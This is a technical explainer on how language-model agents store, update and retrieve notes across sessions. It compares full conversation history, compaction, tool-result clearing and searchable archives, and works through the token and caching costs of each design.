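# Memory tools for language-model agents: keeping stored notes valid and up to date

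## How an agent's history and its stored notes work

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model, such as Claude or GPT, in a loop. The model receives text and picks an action, the program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as more text, until the task is finished. People use agents to write software, search the web and handle customer requests, and one piece of work can stretch over many sessions. Facts change in that time, as when a customer moves house or a deadline slips. To carry facts forward, many agents have memory tools, which are functions the model can call to store a short piece of text (a note) outside the conversation and later read, replace or remove it. All of an agent's notes make up its note store, which may be a folder of files or a database. Keeping notes accurate is harder than writing them, because a note doesn't change when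 the fact it records does. Without maintenance, the store slowly fills with outdated statements.

### The model keeps nothing between calls

Each time a program calls a language model, it sends a text, called the prompt, and gets a text back. The call doesn't change the model. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the interface as "stateless" and gives an example. The greeting "Hello, Claude" on its own counts as 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question, the developer sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question, 30 tokens in all. The developer can even invent the model's earlier replies, and the model will continue from them because it has no record to check them against. When a chatbot seems to remember what somebody typed ten minutes ago, the software around it has put those words back into the prompt.

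A token is the smallest unit of text a model handles, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In *MemGPT*, a paper on an early memory system for agents, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) estimated about 50 tokens for a 250-character chat message. The context window is the maximum number of tokens one call can hold. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything counts toward it, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, every message and tool result so far, and the reply itself. Windows have grown greatly. In January 2024 Packer and colleagues put the original GPT-4 at about 140 such messages and GPT-4 Turbo at about 2,600. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, enough for some 20,000 such messages.

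Agents fill that space much faster than people chatting do, because of tool calls. A model can only produce text, so it cannot look anything up or save a file. The developer therefore describes a set of functions in the prompt, such as one that searches a calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the next steps. The model replies with a structured request containing the function's name and the values to pass to it. The program runs the function, appends the request and the result to the conversation, and calls the model again with the full conversation. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no further request. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, a modest amount for an agent that reads files, the fiftieth call carries about 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them from earlier calls. The raw history is this full record of messages and tool results, which the model rereads at every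 call.

Some services now store the raw history on their own servers. Anthropic offers this in a trial version that drops a conversation five minutes after its last request, and OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default. The developer then sends only the new message, which saves some bookkeeping but changes little else, since OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input on each request.

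Memory tools work like any other tool. The model requests that a line of text be added to a file, and the program writes it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the developer choose the storage, which may be a disk, a database or anything else. The notes are in ordinary storage with no special link to the model, so a note can affect an answer only if the program puts it back into a prompt.

### A meeting moves from Tuesday to Thursday

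A user might tell an agent, "The budget meeting is on Tuesday." Forty messages later the user writes, "Let's move the budget meeting to Thursday," and later still asks which day the meeting is on.

When the prompt contains the raw history, the model has both statements in their original order, along with the forty messages between them. It has to find the two statements, link them to the same meeting, and use the later one. Because the history is complete, the model could also report that the meeting moved and who moved it.

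With a note store, the model has whatever the agent chose to keep. Suppose the agent wrote "Budget meeting: Tuesday" after the first message. The notes available in a later session depend on what the agent did after the second message.

| What the agent did on hearing "Thursday" | What the store holds | What a later session can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the note | Thursday | The right day, though not that the meeting moved |
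| Added a second note | Tuesday and Thursday | Either day, unless the notes carry dates |
| Nothing | Tuesday | The wrong day, with no sign of a problem |
| Removed the old note and wrote no new one | Nothing about the meeting | It has to ask |

The third row shows a stale note, one that was true when the agent wrote it but is false now. This is the worst of the four outcomes for the user, who gets a confident wrong answer. The outcome in the second row is less bad than it looks if each note has a date, because the model can then do what it would have done with the raw history.

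The raw history loses nothing, but it takes up thousands of tokens, while a one-line note takes up perhaps ten. The note is also still available a month later, in a new session whose prompt starts out empty.

### When the history outgrows the window

If the input alone is larger than the window, Anthropic's interface rejects the request with the message "prompt is too long". Problems usually start earlier because accuracy and recall fall as the prompt grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. Developers therefore have a reason to trim the history well before it reaches the limit.

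The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest messages first. Some chat products do this on a rolling basis. In the meeting example, truncation fails in a fairly benign way. It drops the statement about Tuesday before the one about Thursday, so the model's context contains only the correct day for a while, and then neither day.

Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary that a model writes. In an example in Anthropic's *Context editing*, it shortens the history of an agent that has read 52 files from nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand, which cover the task, the findings so far, the next steps and the user's preferences. The agent then works from the summary as if it were the conversation. Details the summary leaves out are gone from the prompt, and repeated summarising loses more of them. Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*,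 gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. Du says the example mirrors reported failures in deployed assistants.

Packer and colleagues measured something close to this loss by asking models questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 got 32.1% right when it worked from a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when their system let it search the full record. The five sessions came to only about sixty messages, which by the paper's estimate would have fitted whole into GPT-4's window, so the gap mostly reflects what the summary dropped. Current models probably write better summaries than those of 2023, but Anthropic still lists tasks that need precise recall of early details as a poor fit for compaction.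 Its *Compaction overview* suggests either keeping the last few turns word for word or writing a custom prompt for the summary. Developers who use OpenAI's version cannot check the result by reading it, because the service returns an encrypted item.

A narrower method clears only old tool results. By default, Anthropic's version starts once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results, and replaces each older result with a placeholder. This suits agents that read many files or web pages, since they can usually read them again. It is riskier when the agent can't get a result again or has no reason to think it should look again.

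Notes are the remaining option, and they combine well with the others. In MemGPT, the program warns the model when the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, so that the model can save what matters. When the window is full, the program evicts about half a window's worth of messages and folds them into a running summary, while the originals stay in a database that the model can search. Anthropic's service gives a similar warning before it clears tool results. When Anthropic launched this clearing feature and its memory tool, it reported in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* that clearing alone improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and clearing together with the memory tool by 39%, so most of the gain came from clearing. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since retired from its own platform, and the figures do not separate notes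 that were still correct from notes that were not.

A compaction summary replaces the history inside the prompt, and the model writes it all at once when space runs short. A note may contain the same sentence as a summary, but it is stored outside the prompt. The agent can write or correct notes at any time, one fact at a time, which makes it possible to keep the store up to date.

### Four operations, and how each goes wrong

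An agent needs four operations on its store: add a note, replace one, remove one, read. Du arranges them in a cycle of writing, managing and reading, and puts the cycle into two formulas:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent has an input x, a memory M and some goals g. The function R reads whatever is relevant to the input from memory, and the model π picks an action a. Then U produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o from the outside world and any reward signal r. Du stresses that U has to merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete notes, as well as append new ones. The action depends on the memory, and the next memory depends on the action. For example, if a stale note leads an agent to book a room for the wrong day and the agent records the booking, the store then contains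 two notes with the same wrong day.

An agent may fail to save something it will need later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that a model must decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of the redesign of ChatGPT's memory, describes this problem in the first version. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and mostly on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, so anything a user mentioned in passing was likely to be lost. A note can also be wrong or too vague from the start. "Meeting moved to Thursday" is useless a month later, when nobody can tell which meeting or which Thursday.

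To replace a note, the agent must notice that a new statement updates a fact it has already stored. This is harder when the wording differs, as when the note reads "Finance review, Tue 10:00" and the user writes "can we do the money thing Thursday instead?" If the agent misses the link, it adds a second note and leaves the first in place. A replacement can also fail mechanically, for instance when the tool requires the exact old wording and the model misquotes it.

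An agent can delete a note that it will need later, and the fact is then lost unless the program keeps an archive. Deleting too little seems to be far more common. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a store "accumulates duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies twelve published memory systems by what they do to notes after storing them. Ten can update a note, but only five filter out outdated or useless ones. Users can also leave notes behind by mistake. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which introduced the feature, warned that deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT drew from it.

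Reading can fail even when the store contains the right note. The agent may never check the store, which is presumably why Anthropic's service automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else, with the reminder that "your context window might be reset at any moment". A search may also return the wrong note. If the store still holds the old version of a fact alongside the new one, a search may return both, which is known as contamination, and the model then has to choose between them. Retrieving more notes does not solve these problems because, as Du points out, a model's attention to any single item weakens as more text goes into the prompt.

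Most of these failures look the same to the user. If the agent wrongly says a meeting is on Tuesday, the user can't tell from that answer alone whether the agent never recorded the change, recorded it without removing the old note, or had the right note and ignored it.

### Where the idea came from

MemGPT, which a group at Berkeley published in October 2023, was the first well-known agent to edit its own memory through function calls. Its design comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched them that April. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) found that they ran on a single tool called "bio", whose notes the program placed in the prompt of every later conversation. Anthropic released its memory tool in September 2025. By then OpenAI had started to supplement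 its saved notes with a background process that it calls dreaming, which draws on past chats to write and revise memories outside any conversation. In 2026 it made that process the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. Anthropic adopted the method and the name for its own agents in May 2026 (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026; SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026).

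## When to rely on the conversation history and when on notes

With a context window of a million tokens, a developer can often skip note-taking and send the whole history with every call. For a short conversation, this is probably the most reliable way to handle a changing fact, because the model sees every version of it in order. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested frontier models on artificial chats with plainly worded updates, such as "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now". Models that read the full history answered every question correctly.

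A conversation history gets harder to use as it grows. Notes stay short, but they lack whatever the writer left out, and summaries have the same weakness. In one test in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide for developers (Isabella He, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight reviews of ageing research, about 41,000 tokens each, and the service then compacted them into 2,783 tokens. The summary contained all three of the main facts tested, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures tested from the appendix tables. An agent can recover such a figure by reopening the document, but it can reopen a conversation only if the program has saved it.

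### Supersede: the same questions from history and from notes

LongMemEval is a public benchmark of long chat histories, and 78 of its questions concern facts that a user states in one session and changes in a later one. Patel tested models on these questions in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained the relevant sessions, usually two per question. In the second, the model read one session at a time and, after each, rewrote a notes field of at most 300 characters, about 60 tokens. It could not reread any session and had to answer from the notes alone.

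| Model | Correct from the history | Correct from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 got 13 questions right only with the history and one right only with the notes, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the notes score rose by 14 points and the history score by 10, and GPT-5.4 has the smallest gap of the three models. Newer models may well narrow it further. Patel concludes that stronger models don't solve the problem because accuracy from notes climbs far more slowly than accuracy from the history, but these scores don't really support that.

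Patel then made the conversations longer. GPT-4.1-mini answered 25 of the questions again, with the relevant sessions scattered among unrelated ones, about 48 sessions and 122,000 tokens in all. With the same 300 characters of notes, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Making the notes field 24 times larger, about 7,150 characters, corrected four answers but made four others wrong, so accuracy stayed at 28%.

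One plausible reason is that the model rewrote the whole field after every session and could drop or garble something each time. If a rewrite loses a given fact just 2 to 4% of the time, that alone would account for the fall from 68% to 28%, and extra room would do little to prevent it. Tools that edit one note and leave the others unchanged should avoid most of this loss, but Patel didn't test any.

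The experiment also doesn't compare history with notes on long conversations, which is the comparison a developer most needs. Patel ran the full-history version only on the sessions that contained the answer, never on the 48-session conversations. In the notes version, the model had to compress two sessions, roughly 5,000 tokens, into a 60-token field. The added sessions made the conversation longer without changing the fact any more often, so the experiment doesn't test rapid change.

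It isn't clear that outdated notes caused the errors. Patel quotes two wrong answers, and in both the model was missing the fact. Asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel. The scoring only checked for the current value, so the figures don't separate forgotten facts from outdated ones. Patel also works for Vrin, which sells memory software and would benefit from a finding that neither better models nor more space closes the gap. Patel has published the code and data, and also trains a small model to keep better notes, with modest results.

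### A test that favours notes

Notes did help in Anthropic's internal evaluation of search agents. Clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool brought the improvement to 39%, so notes raised the score by about 8% over clearing alone. Anthropic reported no run with notes and an intact history, so the test can't show whether notes help an agent that still has its full record or only make up for what clearing removes. The announcement also omits the number of tasks and the baseline score, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 56 or from 60 to 83.

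Anthropic also reports an 84% cut in tokens from clearing alone, in a separate web-search test of 100 turns. Without clearing, agents in that test filled their context windows and failed.

These results are compatible with Patel's, because Patel's models read a history of only a few thousand tokens, which is easy for any current model, while Anthropic's agents had far more text than they could use. Notes did worse than a short history, but notes combined with clearing did better than an overflowing one.

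### Why a long history becomes hard to use

Context rot is the loss of accuracy as a prompt grows. The name comes from a 2025 report on 18 leading models (Liu, 2026, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*), and later models still show the effect. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev, a model that can only choose among set options, scored 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, which may have been harder. But accuracy also fell, both for Jev and for ordinary language models, on tests that set the same kind of question in texts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All of them made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

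A further problem for agents is that their histories fill with their own failed attempts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.0, on research tasks with context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more. Many runs ended long before the window was full, either without an answer or with a wrong one that the model had called uncertain in its reasoning. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs ended this way. These endings became more common as failed searches accumulated in the history, and prompting the model to keep searching lowered the rate by less than half a percentage point.

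Shrinking the history worked much better. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods, and all of them raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp, from 35% to between 44% and 54%. The best one handed subtasks to separate agents that returned only a summary. Some of the gain came from extra work, since the agents made two to three times as many tool calls. Many runs hit the turn limit without answering. On a benchmark where fewer runs had ended early, the largest gain was six points. Still, for an agent deep in a search, a one-line note that a lead failed may be more useful than the full record of following it.

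Length may not even be the main cause. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length. Liu then filled the same space with similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the river, and accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens in its prompt. The share that falls on the evidence is

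a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Unrelated text scores low and adds little to the sum, while a near copy of the evidence can add about as much as the evidence itself. Over 126,473 trials on five models, this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did. Length explained at most 8%.

Liu tested small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, on an artificial task. The rival sentences have the same wording as the true one and no date, so even a perfect reader could only guess between them. This ambiguity probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because guessing evenly between two codes would halve the probability of the right one, and with one rival Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability typically fell to about a quarter. In a real chat, order and wording usually show which value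 is current, and GPT-5.4's 92% in Patel's test suggests that large models use those cues well over a short stretch. But each change to a fact adds another outdated value to the history, so the current time of a meeting is harder to find after eight moves than after one.

### MemoProAgent: a year of memories

Some histories fit into a million-token window but are still of little use there. In *MemoProAgent*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built records of a year in a simulated user's life, averaging about 618,000 tokens, and gave them to an assistant that watches video from the user's point of view. The assistant should speak up when a memory makes a reminder useful. For instance, if the user passes sparkling water in a shop, it should recall that the last bottle at home ran out yesterday. Only about 0.2% of each record is relevant to the reminder. The assistant succeeds on a clip only if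 it speaks exactly once, at the right time and with the right content.

The best of four models succeeded on 6.1% of clips with the full record in the prompt, cut to the most recent part where it didn't fit. The best result was 4.4% with a summary of 200 to 300 words and 15% with a search of the record at every step. With the full record, GPT-5.3-Chat had the right fact and could use it, but couldn't tell when it mattered. It gave the right reminder at the right time on 84% of the clips, but it spoke more than once on nearly all of them and so scored zero.

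To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues supplied the right memories by hand on 150 clips. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded on 96% when these memories appeared only at the right moment, and on 38% when they were always in the prompt. It succeeded on 15% when the program supplied search results at the right moment instead. The team's system stores events and lasting facts in a linked graph and uses a separate model call to decide whether a memory is worth an interruption. It reached 38% with GPT-5.3-Chat and, after some training, 42% with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. On a sample of 150 clips, removing the separate model call lowered Qwen's score from 37% to 24%. Hiding the assistant's earlier remarks lowered it to 8%, so a few lines of verbatim recent history mattered more than any part of the memory system.

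This task is harder than most uses of memory because no question guides the search. The low scores show that models do worse with every fact in the prompt than with only the few that matter. A model may still be able to answer a direct question, such as "do I still have sparkling water?", from a year of notes.

### Notes plus a searchable archive

A developer can combine the two by saving every message to a file, keeping only notes or a summary in the prompt, and giving the model a tool to search the file. MemGPT did something like this in 2023. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested a very simple version called GrepMem. When the prompt nears its limit, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The program also appends every message and tool result to a text file, which the model can search for words or patterns. Yang and colleagues compared GrepMem with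 four other designs, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B with a window of about 33,000 tokens and training each version in the same way.

| What the agent keeps | Three research questions at once | Exact values from a long stream | Finding and counting log entries | Questions about a recorded agent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, stopping when the window is full | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Summary only | 38% | 14% | 7% | 45% |
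| History with old tool results hidden | 35% | 21% | 7% | 45% |
| MemGPT-style notes and search | 40% | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Summary and searchable log (GrepMem) | 47% | 97% | 95% | 46% |

The streams of values and log entries ran to as many as 968,000 tokens, and the model saw the questions only after reading them. It couldn't know which of thousands of values to keep in a summary, so the archive helped greatly. The archive made almost no difference on the recorded agent runs, where many questions concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can hold. There GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary alone for a gain of less than one point. The agent also had to learn to use the search tool. Before training, the agent with the archive scored 41% on the research questions, while the agent with only a summary scored 45%.

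Searching an archive can miss updates to facts, a weakness these tests hardly cover. GrepMem finds only text that matches the search pattern. If the file contains "The budget meeting is on Tuesday" and, weeks later, "can we do the money thing Thursday instead?", a search for "budget meeting" returns only the first message, so the model gets the outdated day, supported by a real quotation. An up-to-date note is better for a fact's present value, and the archive is better for exact wording and for the past.

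Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared several designs over time, using simulated users whose facts have start and end dates. After three weeks of chats and emails, reading the full history did at least as well as any memory system. A size-limited set of curated notes scored 94% at three weeks, but by nine weeks it had begun to drop old material, and its recall of early facts had fallen from 96% to 72%. The best memory system was layered. It kept an unlimited store that recorded where each fact came from, had a model maintain a short overview, and searched the store for each question. At nine weeks Spencer found no clear winner between this system and the full history, because one automatic judge scored the layered system higher and another the history. The layered system read about half as much text per question. Spencer distributes it as an open-source library and so has a stake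 in the ranking, though a tie with plain history does little to promote it. When the most accurate system was wrong, it nearly always gave a specific wrong answer, and it declined to answer only 8 times in 972.

An archive has to include both sides of the conversation. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, kept all of a user's messages but dropped the other messages unless they were among the last three in the chat. Qwen2.5-14B then did better on requirements the user had stated outright and worse when the user had accepted an earlier offer. If the user writes "I'll take the item you offered" and the offer is gone, the agent can't tell from the remaining text what the item was. Notes have the same problem when the agent copies a user's words without recording what they refer to.

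An agent's plans and unspoken decisions belong in notes, because even a complete conversation history leaves them out. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host the word-guessing game. A model may settle on a word while reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. When two words still fit the letters shown, the rules may require a different response to the next guess for each word. A model that sees only the public conversation will respond the same way whichever word it had picked. Baldelli and colleagues played four turns and then asked each model about several words that still fit. Models with only the conversation stuck to a single word in 2 to 12% of games. Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, did no better. When the program made the model rewrite a short private note at every turn, the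 figure rose to between 76% and 100%. Letting the model decide when to update the note was less reliable, at 12 to 78%.

### Choosing by length, change and detail

The choice depends first on length. If the work fits in one session and the history stays within some tens of thousands of tokens, sending all of it is the safest choice. Spencer cites a 2025 benchmark in which reading everything beat searching a memory store for up to about 150 conversations. There is no agreed length at which to stop sending the full history. Anthropic's service starts clearing tool results at 100,000 tokens by default, and Xia and colleagues began summarising at between 32,000 and 96,000, while the largest current models may handle much more. A developer can find the limit for a particular model by asking the same questions with more and more unrelated history around them. Past that limit, or whenever a new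 session starts with an empty prompt, the agent needs notes.

A fact that changes often deserves a note even while the history still fits in the prompt, because the model can confuse the old values there with the current one. The agent should replace and date the note each time the fact changes. Facts that rarely change need less care, but someone has to make sure they aren't removed to stay within a size limit.

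When exact details matter, such as amounts, account numbers or the precise terms of an instruction, the program should keep the full log and let the agent search it. If users only ask about the gist, a summary works nearly as well and uses fewer tokens. For the budget meeting, the prompt would contain a note such as "Budget meeting: Thursday (moved from Tuesday on 3 March)", and the archive would hold the original messages in case anyone asks who moved it.

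## What history and notes cost in tokens, money and time

Model providers charge for each token a program sends and each token the model writes. If an agent resends its whole history, the provider charges for the early messages again at every call, so the input bill grows much faster than the conversation.

### Resending the history

Suppose each turn is one call to the model and adds d tokens to the history. The first call carries d tokens, the second 2d, and the call at turn T carries T·d. The total is

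d + 2d + … + T·d = d·T(T + 1)/2

If each turn adds d = 2,000 tokens, a hundred turns use 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million input tokens, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. Two hundred turns use about 40 million.

Now suppose the program uses a sliding window, sending 3,000 tokens of notes and only the last ten turns with each call. No call carries more than 23,000 tokens, and a hundred calls carry 2.2 million in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, sending the whole history costs about $81 and using the sliding window about $18. These figures leave out the model's replies, which cost the same either way.

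### How prompt caching changes the sum

In practice nobody needs to pay $81, because providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed. For each token in a prompt, a model computes numbers that depend on that token and everything before it. Prompt caching saves those numbers for reuse.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the service processes the whole prompt on the first request and saves the result up to a marked point, the breakpoint. On the next request, it checks whether the text up to the new breakpoint exactly matches a saved entry. If not, it steps backwards through the prompt one block at a time (such as a message or a tool result), checking up to 20 positions. When it finds a match, it loads the saved result, processes only the text after that point, and saves a new, longer entry.

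An agent that only appends to its history gets nearly all of each prompt from the cache. If one word near the top changes, everything after it has to be processed again.

Until recently a cached token usually cost a tenth of the normal price. Over the hundred turns, the model reads 0.2 million new tokens and 9.9 million cached ones, which cost as much as 0.99 million at full price. With caching, the history therefore costs the equivalent of 1.2 million full-price tokens instead of 10.1 million. The sliding window hardly benefits. Once it starts dropping turns, the text right after the notes changes with every call, so the service can reuse only the cached notes and charges full price for the other 20,000 tokens. The sliding window's total is about 1.9 million, which is more than the history costs, even though the window sends less text.

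In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic now charges 2.5% of the input price for cache reads on Fable 5.2, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% on most older models. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 5%.

Saving text to the cache costs extra. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for input cached for five minutes and $8 for input cached for an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra charges $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input cached for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. The 25% surcharge for the shorter period pays for itself the first time the text is reused. If reading cached text costs a tenth of the ordinary price, OpenAI calculates that ten requests with the same opening text cost 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing that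 text once, compared with 10 times without a cache.

The table gives the cost of the 100-turn session in millions of full-price tokens, including the 25% surcharge. In the last column, the program lets the history grow to 30 turns, then cuts it to the latest 10 in one go.

| Price of a cached token | Full history | Notes and last ten turns | Notes and 10 to 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 10.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
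| 10% (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.24 | 1.87 | 0.71 |
| 5% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.53 |
| 2.5% (Fable 5.2) | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.44 |

Cutting in batches is the cheapest design in every row with caching, because the program invalidates the cache only four times in a hundred turns. On Fable 5.2, though, it saves little: the session costs about $3.50, against $4 with the full history. At this length, money is no longer much of a reason to prefer notes, and the loss of accuracy in long prompts matters more. The saving is larger in very long sessions. Over 500 turns, enough to fill a million-token window, the full history costs about $60 on Fable 5.2 and the batched design about $18.

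Token counts are therefore a poor guide to cost. Clearing cut token use by 84% in Anthropic's web-search test, but the saving in money depends on how many of those tokens would have come from the cache.

### Pauses, clearing and edited notes

Anthropic's cache entries expire after five minutes by default, and each use renews them for free. If a user of Fable 5.2 goes to lunch after turn 100, the next call has to process and cache 200,000 tokens again, which costs about $2. Reading them from the cache would have cost 4 cents, and the whole session up to that point cost about $4. The one-hour cache costs double the input price, which would add about $1.20 to the session, so a single lunch break late in the session justifies it.

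Clearing old text also breaks the cache, because everything after the cut has to go through the model again. Say the program removes X tokens and S tokens come after them. If w is the price of writing to the cache and r the price of reading from it, both as a fraction of the input price, the cut costs (w − r)·S once and saves r·X at every call. It has paid for itself after

n = (w − r)·S / (r·X)

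calls. Take S = 20,000 and w = 1.25. Removing one old search result of 5,000 tokens pays off after 46 calls if cached tokens cost 10%, and only after 196 calls at Fable 5.2's rate. Removing 100,000 tokens in one go pays off after three calls and ten calls respectively. For this reason Anthropic recommends clearing a lot at once and provides a setting, clear_at_least, that blocks any clearing too small to be worth it. The example in its November 2025 documentation sets the minimum at 5,000 tokens, which looks too low for today's cache prices if only money counts.

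Notes at the top of the prompt cause the same problem. The service reads tool descriptions first, then the developer's instructions, then the conversation, and developers often put notes among the instructions. If the agent changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a ten-token note at turn 100, the service must reprocess the whole history, which costs about $2 on Fable 5.2. An agent that edited its notes at every turn would lose the whole discount on the history and again pay for 10.1 million tokens, or the equivalent of 12.6 million with the surcharge for writing to the cache.

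There are several ways round this:

- The program can load the notes once, at the start of a session, and leave that copy alone until the next one, as the open-source agent Hermes does. The copy may go out of date during the session, but the message that changed the fact is further down in the same prompt.
- It can add the correction as a new message at the end. Anthropic introduced a form of system message for this with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI likewise advises moving changing text into later messages. This costs only a few dozen tokens per change, though the outdated note stays in the prompt until the program rebuilds it.
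- It can put the notes last, after the history, and send the current version each time. The model then never sees an outdated note, but 3,000 tokens at full price over a hundred calls add $2.40 on Fable 5.2.
- The agent can read its notes through a tool, as it does with Anthropic's memory tool. The text it reads becomes part of the history, and later edits to the file don't touch the prompt.

When the notes come last in the prompt, the developer has to put the breakpoint just before them. Anthropic's automatic setting puts it at the end of the prompt, which here changes at every call, so the customer pays the surcharge each time and the service never finds a match. The sliding window has the same problem, and with the automatic setting it would cost the equivalent of about 2.6 million tokens, compared with 2.2 million without caching.

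### Anthropic's measurements

He ran the research task with the eight reviews of ageing research once under each of several settings, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The program logged the size of every prompt, and the totals show a different pattern from the peak sizes that the guide emphasises.

| Setting | Calls | Largest logged prompt | All input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 5 | 335,279 | 1.00 million |
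| Clearing old tool results | 7 | 173,137 | 1.02 million |
| Compaction | 7 | 169,164 | about 0.7 million |
| Clearing, compaction and notes | 13 | 169,938 | about 0.7 million |

Clearing halved the largest prompt but saved no tokens overall, because the agent needed two more calls, each with about 170,000 tokens. After the clearing, it recorded an empty finding in two of its calls. The totals for compaction include an estimate for the call that wrote the summary, which had to read 250,000 to 330,000 tokens and isn't counted in the logged sizes. The task also suits clearing poorly, because four long documents arrive at once and the agent needs them all. An agent that makes many small calls would gain more.

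In the first session of the experiment with notes, the agent read four of the reviews and saved a file of about 3,000 tokens. In the second, it had to compare all eight organisms. With the file, it read only the four missing reviews and used 0.53 million input tokens over six calls, compared with 1.18 million over nine calls when it had no file and read all eight. At Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million input tokens, the file saved about $2 in the second session. The output tokens for writing the file cost less than 5 cents, but the call that wrote it also carried 168,000 tokens of history, which cost 50 cents without caching.

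This is close to the best case for notes. The file replaced long documents that never change, so the agent didn't need to check or correct its notes.

### What the notes themselves cost

The memory tool adds a fixed number of tokens to every call, since Anthropic bills tool descriptions as input. In He's runs, the first call took 1,058 tokens without the memory tool and about 1,950 with it, although part of the difference comes from the wording of the task. An extra 900 tokens per call adds up to 90,000 over a hundred calls, almost all of them read from the cache. The description only becomes expensive if the program adds or removes the tool partway through a session, because tool descriptions come first in the prompt and changing them prevents the rest from being read from the cache. OpenAI recommends keeping the tool list unchanged and using a separate setting to switch tools off.

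Saving a note usually takes an extra model call, which includes the full history. Late in the hundred-turn session, this costs about 4 cents on Fable 5.2, or nothing extra if the model requests the note in the same reply as another tool call.

Long rewrites cost much more than short edits. On both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. In Patel's longer test, the model read 122,000 tokens in about 48 sessions and rewrote its notes after each one. With the larger field of some 7,150 characters, or about 1,400 tokens, a full rewrite each time would produce about 69,000 output tokens. These would cost the same as about 340,000 input tokens, nearly three times the price of reading the conversations. Changing one 50-token line per session would cost the same as only 12,000 input tokens.

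Answering a question from the full history on a new day, with no cache left, takes 122,000 tokens, while answering from the notes takes about 1,400. Counting the notes that the model rereads at each session, the savings cover the cost of the store by the fifth question with full rewrites and by the second with short edits. However, Patel's model got most answers wrong from notes of that size, so the cheaper answers would be of little use. An archive like GrepMem's costs almost nothing to build, but each search adds to the cost.

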